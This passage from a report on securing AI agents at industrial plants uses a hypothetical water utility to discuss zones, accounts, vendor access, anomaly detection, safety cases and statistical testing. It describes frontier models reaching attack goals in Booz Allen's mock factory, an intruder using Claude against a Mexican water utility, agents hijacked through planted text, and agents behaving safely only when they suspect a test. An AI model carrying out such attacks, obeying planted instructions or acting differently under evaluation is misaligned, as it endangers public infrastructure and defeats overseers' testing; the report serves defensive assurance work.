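False alarms could cause even more trouble because attacks are rare. A year has about 1.05 million 30-second periods, so an agent that wrongly orders a reset in one period in 10,000 would interrupt the plant about 105 times a year. With one real intrusion a year, nearly all of its resets would be needless. Every test Le and Stadler describe included an attacker, so their results don't show how often the agent would interrupt a plant that wasn't under attack.

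An attacker who can't reach the PLCs might also exploit the agent by producing traffic that looks like an attack on them, so that the agent causes the interruption. The attackers in the study all tried to tamper with the tanks, so this remains untested.

### When people are too slow

Slow detection and fast attacks are a serious argument for giving such agents more freedom anyway. In the 2026 SANS survey, organisations detected only 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours, while agents in the laboratory test mentioned earlier reached industrial controls in about 16 minutes. If nobody notices an intruder until the next day, requiring a person to approve each response gives the intruder even more time. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, argues that attackers with AI are outpacing traditional defences, and recommends making AI-enabled defence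 easier to use in OT. The coalition represents industry, but its report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, some of them from government.

This is a good argument for faster detection and, in some cases, faster action, but a weaker one for letting an agent interrupt a physical process. When people would react seconds too late, as with a short circuit on a power line, fixed protective equipment already acts faster than an agent that decides every 30 seconds. When they would react minutes or hours too late, engineers can often choose a quick response that leaves the process running.

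At the water utility, software could cut the link between the office and the control network as soon as it detects signs of a possible intruder. The PLCs would keep filling the tanks, and operators could still use their screens. A false alarm would leave the office without some data and lock out the engineer who approves urgent actions from home, so the utility would need somebody on site or another way for the engineer to connect.

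The same approach could give the reboot agent some freedom. It might reset a supervisory computer on its own if another is still working. It might also reset a tank's control process if the tank is between 4 and 5 metres deep, no fire is burning and the agent hasn't already done so that day. Engineers would first have to check what the pumps do while the PLC restarts. Resetting everything would always require a person. Fixed software would enforce these conditions, and the float switch and overflow pipe would keep working throughout.

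In some cases, waiting and acting are both still dangerous. If an intruder is changing the chlorine dose at night and nobody answers the phone, a hardwired cut-out can stop the dosing unit, and a linked valve can keep untreated water out of the tanks. The town can then use stored water for some hours while someone drives to the plant. An owner who wants people to make such decisions can give them more time by installing a larger tank, though a power grid has much less storage.

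## Where existing industrial controls fall short

Cutting the link between the office and control networks works only if the utility has kept the two separate. Most plants have controls for this and similar purposes, which engineers designed for people and for machines that do the same thing every day, rather than for agents. Six common controls still help, but each depends on an assumption that an agent can violate.

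| Control | What it assumes | What an agent changes | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones and conduits | Traffic between parts of the plant is limited and predictable | It needs data from many parts, and planted text can travel inside permitted traffic | Firewalls limit which machines the agent can reach |
| Shared operator accounts | Only staff can get to the keyboard | Software can use the password from elsewhere, and the log doesn't distinguish it from an operator | Locked rooms, and a separate account for the agent |
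| Protocols without authentication | Only trusted machines can reach the equipment | A hijacked agent may run on a trusted machine | A gateway in front of the PLC, and limits in the equipment itself |
| Vendor remote access | A known technician connects to do one job | The technician may hand the session to an agent, which works much faster | Connections that stay closed by default, and read-only sessions |
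| Change management | Changes are few, and somebody can describe them beforehand | It may make many small changes a day, and a new model can alter its behaviour | Review of the agent's limits, and comparison with an approved copy |
| Anomaly detection | Normal traffic repeats itself | Its normal traffic varies | Fixed rules about what must never happen |

### Zones, conduits and security levels

Owners who follow IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, divide a plant into zones. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. The water utility might have five zones: the office, the control room, the pumping station, the dosing unit and the safety systems. A firewall on the conduit between the office and the control room would let the historian send readings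 out and would block nearly everything else.

The owner gives each zone a target security level, which describes the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems |
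| 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, the same specific knowledge and high motivation |

A zone's target security level can differ from the level it achieves. A gateway may be capable of level 3, but it will achieve much less if it still has its factory password.

Agents are hard to fit into this design because they are most useful when they can combine data from the whole plant. According to an article from the IEEE Computer Society, agentic AI in industry requires data to move more freely between equipment, control systems and analytics. If the utility gives an agent a direct connection to all five zones, anyone who hijacks the agent can reach all five.

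Putting the agents in a sixth zone with two conduits would be safer. The historian would send readings in through one, and the agents would send commands to the gateway through the other. The agents would still see data from the whole plant, but they couldn't open a connection to any part of it.

No arrangement of zones protects against false or planted text. A contractor's report with the wrong pump speed takes the same permitted route as a correct one, and a firewall that checks addresses and protocols will pass both. CISA and its partners also warn, in their April 2026 guide to zero trust in OT, that people misconfigure networks and write rules that are too permissive. They want each zone to be able to run without outside networks, so the pumps should keep filling the tanks if the agents' zone fails.

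### Accounts and protocols that rely on a locked door

Operators in some control rooms share one account so that nobody has to log in during an emergency. The account doesn't show which operator is using it, but only a few people can enter the room, and they can see one another. CISA and its partners accept shared accounts in some plants and note that physical access often serves as a second check on identity.

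Locked doors don't keep an agent out. If an engineer pastes the shared password into the agent's settings, the account works from wherever the agent runs. Staff also have a reason to put off changing the password when an operator leaves, because the change stops the agent from working. The agent therefore needs its own account. For older equipment with only one account, the guide suggests a vault, which is software that stores passwords and makes it easier to change them regularly.

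Equipment further down the network often doesn't require a password. According to CISA and its partners, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. In Modbus, a 1979 protocol that many plants still use, a basic command has no field for proof of the sender's identity. Newer versions of several protocols add a way to check the sender, but owners often leave it off because it complicates connections to older equipment.

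An agent could also do damage here without an attacker. The guide warns that actively scanning a network can knock an old device offline. An agent with open access to the pumping station's network might query every device to find out why a reading is missing, which would be sensible in an office but could stop a PLC. The gateway can block those queries if it is the agent's only route to the equipment.

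### Vendors who connect from outside

The maker of the utility's pumps may need to connect remotely a few times a year. The SANS Institute recommends that every such connection go through a controlled gateway or a jump host, a hardened computer used as the entry point. The plant should verify both the person and the device, record the session and require explicit approval for privileged actions. Many operators also open vendor connections only during scheduled maintenance.

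These are good rules for a technician who types commands and reads the replies. If the technician hands the session to an agent, the agent could repeat the 16-minute laboratory intrusion seven times in a two-hour window. The recording may contain thousands of commands, far more than an engineer can review afterwards. The utility doesn't control the vendor's agent and may not know that the vendor uses one.

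The contract should therefore require vendors to disclose any agent that takes part in a session. The utility can make sessions read-only by default and have one of its own engineers approve each change. Shortening the window would help less, because a window short enough to stop a fast agent would force an honest technician to rush.

### Changes that no review board sees

Plants use a procedure called management of change to prevent one person's well-intentioned change from causing an accident. In the version that CISA and its partners describe, engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff all review a proposed change before a manager authorises it. Staff also make a full backup immediately before and after the change.

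Suppose a utility's review board can review ten proposals a week, or 520 a year. An agent that changes equipment settings ten times a day would make 3,650 changes a year, more than the board could review one by one. Human operators also adjust settings without the board's approval, but the utility has trained them and knows roughly how they behave. For an agent, the board should review the permitted range of settings, the largest single change and the conditions under which the agent must stop. The agent can then make individual changes within those limits.

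The board should also review a replacement model, or an edit to the agent's instructions, as it would a new PLC program.

The guide also mentions engineering software that can compare a backup with the code running in a controller. A nightly comparison would help reveal changes to a PLC's program that bypassed the board, whether an agent or a person made them. The utility would need to compare set points separately because an agent may have permission to change some of them.

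### Alarms for unusual behaviour

CISA and its partners distinguish two ways of detecting intruders by their behaviour. A baseline-based detector learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it. A specification-based detector checks traffic against a list of the plant's valid operations.

Baselines work well in OT because the same machines usually exchange the same messages all day. Agents make the traffic less regular, which makes an intruder's commands harder to detect. Suppose operators send the pumping station an average of three commands a day, at random times. An alarm that sounds at nine or more commands in a day will go off falsely on about 1.4 days a year. An intruder could add five commands on an average day without setting it off.

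Suppose the utility then adds an agent that sends ten commands a day on average, also at random. To keep false alarms about as rare, it has to raise the threshold to 24. The average day now has 13 commands, so an intruder can add ten without setting off the alarm, twice as many as before.

The utility can avoid most of this by counting the agent's commands separately, so that the alarm threshold for all other commands can stay at nine. This doesn't help if the intruder has hijacked the agent, because the malicious commands are then counted as the agent's.

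A specification lists what is allowed, regardless of what is usual. The utility's list might allow chlorine changes only from the control room and no more than six pump starts an hour. The seventh start in an hour would then trigger an alarm, even if the agent had a reasonable-looking explanation. Engineers have to write down every valid way of running the plant, and anything they forget will cause false alarms, so the guide recommends working closely with operators.

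### Booz Allen's factory test

Booz Allen, the American consulting firm behind the 16-minute figure, tested AI models against several of these controls at once. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the isolated testbed in Virginia, a mock factory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The firm divided the testbed into layered zones like those of a working plant. It gave the models the boundaries of the network but no code, engineering documents or advice about OT.

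The models met all eight of the firm's objectives, and in the last test they took control of the robot arm and moved it. The 16-minute figure comes from a single run and measures the time from the model's break-in at the perimeter to its first actions in the control zone. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before taking any physical action.

The eight out of eight figure counts objectives, not attempts, so it is not a success rate. Some attempts failed. Firewalls, separate zones and security software on the computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models often changed their approach or found another route.

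Separating the zones protected the plant less than it could have because one SCADA gateway, which the model found, had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices across both production cells, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled that gateway could reach all 14 devices at once and show operators false readings. A plant owner can look for such a machine without buying anything, by listing which computers hold open connections to more than one zone.

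The test gives plant owners good reason to worry about a hijacked agent that is already inside. Such an agent doesn't have to breach the perimeter and may already have valid credentials, so owners can't count on the outer firewall to slow it down. In this test, the controls inside the plant mostly caused delays.

The test doesn't show that every hijacked agent could do the same. The models in the test could write and run their own programs, whereas the water utility's control agent can only send a few kinds of command to a gateway. The firm's staff also gave the models their goals openly, so the test provides little evidence of how easily planted text could turn a maintenance agent into an attacker. The experiment required human sign-off, which a real intruder would have no reason to keep.

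Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments, and the firm also markets Guile, a product for countering AI attackers. This is no reason to dismiss the test, but the firm chose the testbed, objectives and rules. A public laboratory running such a test would have less to gain from an alarming result. Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other OT, could provide tests of this kind. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced it in July.

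In a separate index, Booz Allen (2026) ranks models by their ability to attack ordinary IT networks and find software flaws. Every US provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks, for example by training models to refuse or by screening user requests. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash can attack from a user's own computer, where no provider screens or monitors it. A utility that runs its model on site likewise keeps its plant data private but loses the provider's screening, which might have detected a hijacked agent.

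### An intruder at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help compromise several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos's *AI in the Breach* describes what the company learned from more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) dates Dragos's original report to 6 May.

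After breaking into the utility's office network, the intruder asked Claude to gather information about it. Without being told to look for industrial equipment, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to systems that monitor and control the plant, and flagged it as a valuable target. An automated attempt to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the operational technology (OT) environment.

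Control systems often keep poor records, so a lack of evidence of a breach is less reassuring than it would be on an office network. Still, Dragos had unusually detailed material from the intruder's side, and nothing in it pointed to a breach of the OT.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for OT networks, concludes from the case that plants can't rely on prevention alone and also need such monitoring. The advice is reasonable, but the case is weak evidence for it because, as far as anyone can tell, a preventive control stopped the intruder when the AI couldn't guess a password. That defence was thin, though, since the login page required nothing else.

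### A new problem or old neglect

There is a strong case that AI has mostly exposed long-neglected weaknesses. According to Pogorelec, the models in Booz Allen's test relied largely on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, much as a skilled engineer could have. Dragos found no new OT techniques in the Mexican case and says current models don't provide any. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* adds that new malware did not define the most consequential OT activity of 2025. On this view, utilities should protect themselves from AI by changing default passwords and closing unused connections, which were already necessary measures ten years ago.

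The problem is arguably new because neglected plants used to be protected by accident. Few people knew how to attack both an office network and the equipment behind it, and those people had more valuable targets than a town's waterworks. The Mexican intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, but Claude supplied it. In IEC 62443, level 3 attackers differ from level 2 attackers partly in having specific knowledge of control systems. A zone built for level 2 may therefore face attackers who know more about control systems than its owner planned for.

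Tests of planning support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced a working plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The strongest American open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded in 5.2 per cent. Planning an attack is also much easier than carrying one out on a running plant. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its chief technology officer thinks a better one could have improved the results.

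Both arguments fit into one calculation. An attack for ransom is worth trying if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the payment and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose p is 5 per cent and an attempt takes specialists' time worth $15,000. The attacker then needs a victim who would pay more than $300,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, any victim who would pay more than $10,000 becomes worth attacking. A small utility that might pay $50,000 was safe before and is now a target, though nothing in its plant has changed.

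If the utility replaces its default passwords and closes an unused connection, and this cuts p to 0.5 per cent, the attacker again needs a payment above $100,000, even with AI, and the small utility is no longer a worthwhile target. The figures are invented, and a hostile state doesn't count its costs this way, but the example shows why familiar fixes become more valuable as attacks get cheaper.

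Those fixes are hard to make. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can disrupt service. Pogorelec reports that in the six months before mid-October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding. They also shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The weaknesses caused serious harm regardless of which tools the attackers used.

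The threat from outside attackers is therefore better described as old neglect with worse consequences. That description doesn't cover agents that a utility installs itself. A hijacked control agent has valid credentials and a permitted route to the pumps, so changing every default password in the plant wouldn't stop it. Computer scientists have long known about the "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority, but plants have had little experience with trusted software that takes instructions from a contractor's report.

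### Zero trust for equipment that can't check identities

The US guide of 29 April 2026 assumes that an intruder is already in the network. In an office, zero trust usually means that every computer proves its identity, encrypts its traffic and runs security software. CISA and its partners write that applying those methods wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". The Department of War warns in separate guidance that standard IT methods can be ineffective and potentially dangerous in its own OT.

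The guide places many of the checks outside the equipment that can't perform them. An engineer connecting remotely to an old PLC first logs in to a jump host, which can require a password and a second proof of identity. Engineers can also wrap an old protocol in a secure tunnel. One gateway signs and encrypts the command, and a second gateway next to the PLC verifies and decrypts it before passing it on. The cable between the second gateway and the PLC remains unprotected, so it should be short and inside a locked cabinet.

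To avoid delay, CISA and its partners prioritize signatures over encryption. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but leaves the content readable. If a certificate expires, the control room can still read a signed tank level and raise an alarm about the certificate, whereas an encrypted connection that fails for the same reason leaves operators with no reading. CISA and its partners also consider encrypting readings that change every few seconds a poor use of limited computing power, because such readings are often not very sensitive.

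The guide also recommends monitoring copies of the network traffic, because installing security software on old equipment can slow it down or void the warranty. The response to an intrusion depends on what the intruder has reached. Shutting the plant down may be the safest choice if it is the safety network, but the plant can probably keep running if it is an engineering workstation that staff have already disconnected.

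Zones and conduits are still needed. The ISA, the professional society that develops the 62443 standards with the IEC, published a paper in August 2024 on how those standards can achieve the aims of zero trust, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*. A utility that has already divided its plant into zones has done much of the work that zero trust requires.

### What the guide leaves open for agents

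The guide doesn't discuss AI, and it uses the word "agent" only for antivirus-style monitoring software on a computer. Much of its advice still applies to AI agents. For example, read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC limit an AI agent just as well as they limit a contractor.

Identity checks are harder to apply to AI agents. The paper recommends a second proof of identity for remote access, such as a code from a phone, which an agent doesn't have. If the utility puts the code generator on the same server as the agent's password, an intruder who takes over the server gets both. A key inside a security chip is better because an intruder can't copy it, although one who controls the server can still use it. For important sessions, the second proof should come from a person who knows why the agent wants to connect.

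Zero trust also checks each request against identity, context and risk. A hijacked agent can pass all three checks if the planted instruction fits its normal work. The guide has no method for tracing a request back through several agents to the person who authorised it, or for judging whether a sensor reading in a message is true, so an owner has to add the delegation rules and sensor checks described earlier.

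One attempt to join up the official advice comes from a security vendor. Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* lists six controls:

- a documented business case
- a distinct identity for each agent
- access to as few systems as possible
- inspection of sessions while they run
- session logs that the plant's operator keeps
- a tested plan for isolating the agent.

It sensibly starts by treating the agent as an untrusted connection, and the business case is useful because somebody has to explain why the agent needs access. But five of the six controls concern who connects, what they can reach and what happens afterwards. Only the inspection checks commands as they pass, and it would need the true tank level to detect that a well-formed command to stop a pump is a mistake.

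Some of the remaining gaps will close only when owners replace equipment. CISA and its partners advise using procurement to move gradually away from old devices, since newer ones can support secure protocols, logging and separate identities. A PLC that a utility buys in 2027 may still be running in 2042, so the purchase order should require a separate account for each agent, write permissions set per value and a log of who changed what. The supplier should be required to switch these features on before delivery.

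## Evidence that a deployment is safe enough

Before the water utility switches on an agent, even one bought with the right features, somebody has to decide whether the plant will be safe enough with it. Engineers call the basis for that decision assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim. Testers can check a claim such as "No recommended pump setting will take a tank below 3 metres", whereas "The agent is safe" is too vague to justify.

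Compliance and benchmark scores are not enough to show that a deployment is safe, though they are often used that way. A utility can comply with every rule about passwords and logs and still run an agent that empties a tank. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, and it doesn't show which tasks the model fails. Two agents might both score 95 per cent on 200 tasks, one failing ten tasks because of odd wording and the other failing all ten that involve a fire. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. A score based on one run per task measures only capability.

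Some newer measures are more relevant to a plant. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) scores an agent's whole course of action, including how often it acts unsafely, whether it waits for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt it. These figures can serve as evidence in a functional-safety analysis, although the framework isn't a standard for functional safety.

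### A safety case for an agent that recommends pump settings

A safety case lays out a claim, an argument and the evidence so that other people can challenge them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965.

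Suppose a water utility's agent recommends pump settings ten times a day. Fixed software predicts the tank levels and withholds any recommendation that would take a tank below its 3-metre firefighting reserve. An operator accepts or rejects the rest. The utility claims that, with the current model, pumps and staff, the agent's recommendations will take a tank below the reserve no more than once in 100 years.

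| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an unsafe recommendation at most once in 1,000 times | 3,000 simulated situations with no unsafe recommendation | The simulator may leave out rare situations |
| The software misses at most 1 in 100 of those | 300 known unsafe settings, all withheld | The programmer and the tester may have overlooked the same danger |
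| The operator accepts at most one in four of the rest | Drills with planted unsafe recommendations | Operators are more alert in a drill |

Ten recommendations a day make 3,650 a year, of which at most 3.65 are unsafe. The software lets through 1 in 100 of the unsafe ones, and the operator accepts a quarter of those. That gives 3.65 × 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.009 breaches a year, or one in about 110 years, so the claim holds by a small margin.

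The strongest doubt is that all three steps could fail together. A fouled depth sensor that reads a metre too high would mislead the agent, the software and the operator at once. If this caused one in 20 unsafe recommendations, and nothing stopped them, they alone would breach the reserve about every five and a half years. A second depth sensor for the checking software would reduce this risk, but more simulated tests wouldn't help much. The utility might not have thought of buying a second sensor without writing the argument down.

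The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so the utility should also ask someone with no stake in the project to look for flaws in the safety case.

### Safety integrity levels

The limits in that case were the utility's own. For safety functions, such as stopping the pumps when a tank reaches 5.8 metres, industry has a common scale. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, grades them from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. These are the bands as Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives them, with a last column that follows from the calculation in the next part:

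| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Chance of failure per hour, for a function that works continuously | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in the band's weakest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 2,995 |
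| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 29,956 |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the risk they can tolerate. In an example from the IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standard, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to one death about every 800 years. Such a function fails about once in every 80 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 1.

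A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to pump switch. A utility that buys a controller suitable for SIL 2 doesn't have a SIL 2 function if the sensor sticks one time in 20.

IEC 61508 covers random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, and systematic failures, which come from a wrong specification, a software error or a bad modification. Ordinary software fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur. An agent's errors also come from how people built and trained it, but they may appear in one run and not in the next, which makes it hard to reproduce them and confirm that they are gone.

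### What 3,000 tests can show

Statistical testing directly estimates how often a system fails when needed, and IEC 61508 recommends it (*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, 2022). Testers treat the software as a black box and feed it randomly generated inputs (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

Suppose a system fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the testers want n to be large enough that a clean run would be unlikely, say 5 per cent:

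0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

After about 3,000 demands without a failure, the utility can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. If the probability were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at least 95 out of 100 such test series would have produced a failure. In general, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p takes about 3/p demands without a failure. If one failure occurs during the 1-in-1,000 test, the utility needs about 4,700 demands in total for the same confidence.

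Stricter targets require many more tests. Assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The same formula gives about 46,000.

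The water utility's agent makes 3,000 recommendations in 300 days, but these aren't 3,000 independent tests, because ten recommendations on one calm day are nearly the same test repeated. If each day counts as one independent demand, 3,000 demands take more than eight years. Statisticians have worked out cautious bounds that don't assume independence, so related tests still provide some evidence, but the utility can't count each one as an independent test.

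An agent can also meet an overall failure limit while failing often in rare situations. Suppose fires make up 1 in 1,000 of the situations the agent faces, and it mishandles half of them. Its overall failure probability from fires is then 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit, and it would get through 3,000 random tests without a failure about 22 per cent of the time. A town that cares about fires has to test them separately. About 300 varied fire scenarios without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 100 for fires.

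### Why a change or an attacker resets the count

The 3,000 tests apply only to the model tested. When the vendor replaces that model, the utility has to restart the count unless it can show that nothing relevant has changed. With a PLC, engineers can compare the old and new programs line by line and retest the parts that differ, but a model update could change any answer.

Part of the reason, according to a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC (TR 5469), is that adding training data to deal with one risk may also disturb what the model learned about others. For example, an update that makes the agent better at handling power cuts could make it worse at handling fires. In conventional safety software, engineers can usually test each protective measure separately. (The report's text is available in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial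 Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).)

The utility can reduce the problem by saving its test situations and rerunning them on every new version. This takes only computing time, but the results are much less useful if the vendor obtains the situations and trains on them.

Giving the agent a new tool has a similar effect, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the agent passed its tests when it could only read forecasts, and an engineer then lets it message contractors. None of the old tests could have shown it sending a dangerous message.

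An attacker weakens the inference more, because the calculation assumes that situations arrive at random. An agent that fails in 1 situation out of 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests. But an attacker who finds one of the failing situations can reproduce it repeatedly, with a failure probability close to 1 each time. Random testing cannot put a useful limit on the probability of failure under such an attack, however many tests are run.

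Changes to control systems caused incidents long before AI. The IEC's overview cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, in which changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20 per cent and faulty specifications of 44 per cent. The sample is small (44 per cent is 15 incidents), but faulty specifications are a particular problem for testing because a system can pass every test by doing exactly what a faulty specification requires.

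### What simulation and real hardware add

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple tests can be repeated quickly, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and finally in the live plant.

Simulation is the only practical way to test an agent in thousands of varied situations. Testers can combine a stuck sensor, a broken pump and a large fire, which nobody would try on the real plant, and they know the true tank level throughout. The results depend on how closely the simulator matches the plant. If the level in the simulated tank falls by 20 centimetres an hour during a fire and the level in the real one falls by 35, the agent may pass every fire test and still drain the real tank.

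TR 5469 therefore recommends validating the simulator before relying on it. The utility could replay last year's pump commands and compare the simulated levels with the historian's records. This comparison covers only last year's events, so it can't show whether the simulator is accurate for a fire bigger than any on record.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real controllers to a simulated process. For example, the pumping station's spare PLC receives the agent's commands and controls simulated pumps. These tests can expose delays, rejected message formats and PLC behavior after a restart, all of which a pure simulation may get wrong.

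Testing on the real PLC is slow. If each test is a three-hour refill in real time, 3,000 tests run back to back take 375 days. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using virtualised controllers where physical effects don't matter, which makes testing faster but somewhat less realistic. Even tests on the real PLC won't show how a worn bearing or a leaking valve responds.

### Attacking the agent, and the group

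Random tests show how an agent copes with ordinary variety. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or software try to make it fail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend varying the agent's tools and degree of autonomy, the timing of the test and the presence of other agents. They also suggest sampling several responses to the same prompt. If a planted instruction works once in 50 attempts, a tester who tries it once will probably record a pass. The tester would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work.

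Attack tests can prove that a weakness exists, but when testers find none in the time they have, that is only weak evidence that a better-funded attacker would also fail. A safety case therefore shouldn't present the result as a failure probability.

The agencies also recommend red teaming whole groups of agents, and chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. At the utility, they might cut off the forecasting agent during a refill, or have it send a false demand figure. Testing each agent alone would miss the effects on the others, because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. But a group changes whenever any member does. If four agents each get a new model every three months, the group changes 16 times a year, or about every 23 days, so a group test that takes a month is out of date before it ends.

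The methods are also immature. The agencies say that evaluations of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Thapa and colleagues find that research often assumes offline tests, transparent models and attackers with known limits, while operators run plants continuously and use vendors' proprietary models. A published attack success rate may help a utility choose which attacks to try, but it's a poor estimate of what would happen at its own pumping station.

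### Giving autonomy in stages, and watching what happens

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to pull back. The utility might start with a shadow stage, in which nobody sees the agent's recommendations until afterwards. It could then show the recommendations to operators, later let the agent adjust one pump within a narrow range, and then widen that range.

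Each stage limits the harm while evidence comes in from the real plant, but that evidence accumulates slowly. Ninety days without an unsafe recommendation gives 900 demands, which by the 3/p shortcut supports a limit of 1 unsafe recommendation in 300 demands at best. If no pump broke down and no large fire occurred in those 90 days, there is no evidence of how the agent would handle either. The utility should write down its conditions for promotion beforehand and count difficult events as well as days.

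Good performance at one stage also doesn't guarantee good performance at the next. When an agent takes over a pump from operators, the tank levels it reads start to depend on its own decisions instead of theirs, and a small bias can build up overnight. Each move to a new stage therefore needs some new testing in simulation.

Outside reviewers can check whether the argument holds together and whether the hazard list is complete. They are probably most useful on the specification, since the plant's own tests take it for granted. The agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures. A reviewer who sees only the vendor's summary of its tests can't do much more than check the arithmetic, so the contract should give access to test cases and failures. (How independent the reviewer is matters as much here as in an audit.)

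Monitoring a system in service can reveal problems that every earlier method missed. One is drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions come to differ from the training data. A new housing estate, for example, might change the town's evening demand. TR 5469 treats incident statistics from operation as continuing evidence and recommends using reported incidents to update the test scenarios.

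Serious failures are too rare to give early warning that an agent has become less safe. If an update raises the agent's rate of unsafe recommendations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the average time between them falls from 100 days to 20, but the utility would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 20 days. Near misses are more common, so they give earlier warning. Engineers could count recommendations that would bring a tank within 30 centimetres of its reserve, and return the agent to the previous stage if that count doubles.

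### Models that suspect a test

All this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would in service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. One reason they give is that designers optimise agents to perform well on key tests, which can lead an agent to adapt its behaviour to the situation. Their guidance gives no figures for how often this happens.

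Good test results are harder to interpret if an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent sends an unsafe command in 10 per cent of runs when it believes the plant is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of the testers' runs, they will measure an unsafe rate of 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the rate they care about. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

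An agent that often suspects it is being tested may also do so after deployment and treat a real pump as a simulated one. Nobody knows whether that would make it more careful or less.

Testers can make tests more like real work, for instance by replaying real alarms, complete with misspelt notes and missing readings. The shadow stage helps because the agent receives real inputs. The utility can also compare how often the agent asks for forbidden settings in tests and in service. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test results, though similar rates wouldn't prove them reliable, because the agent may have had no occasion to misbehave.

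### The standards in December 2026

IEC 61508 sets out an established way to build a safety function from sensors, controllers and switches, but it doesn't cover AI. According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it.

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. Its most useful part for an owner is a scale of how close AI comes to a safety function:

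| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions | A model decides when to trip the pumps |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making its decisions | A model checks the trip sensor for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | An assistant helps write the trip controller's program |
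| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent's pump settings change how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside, and unable to affect it because of separation and behaviour control | An agent writes monthly reports from a one-way copy of the data |

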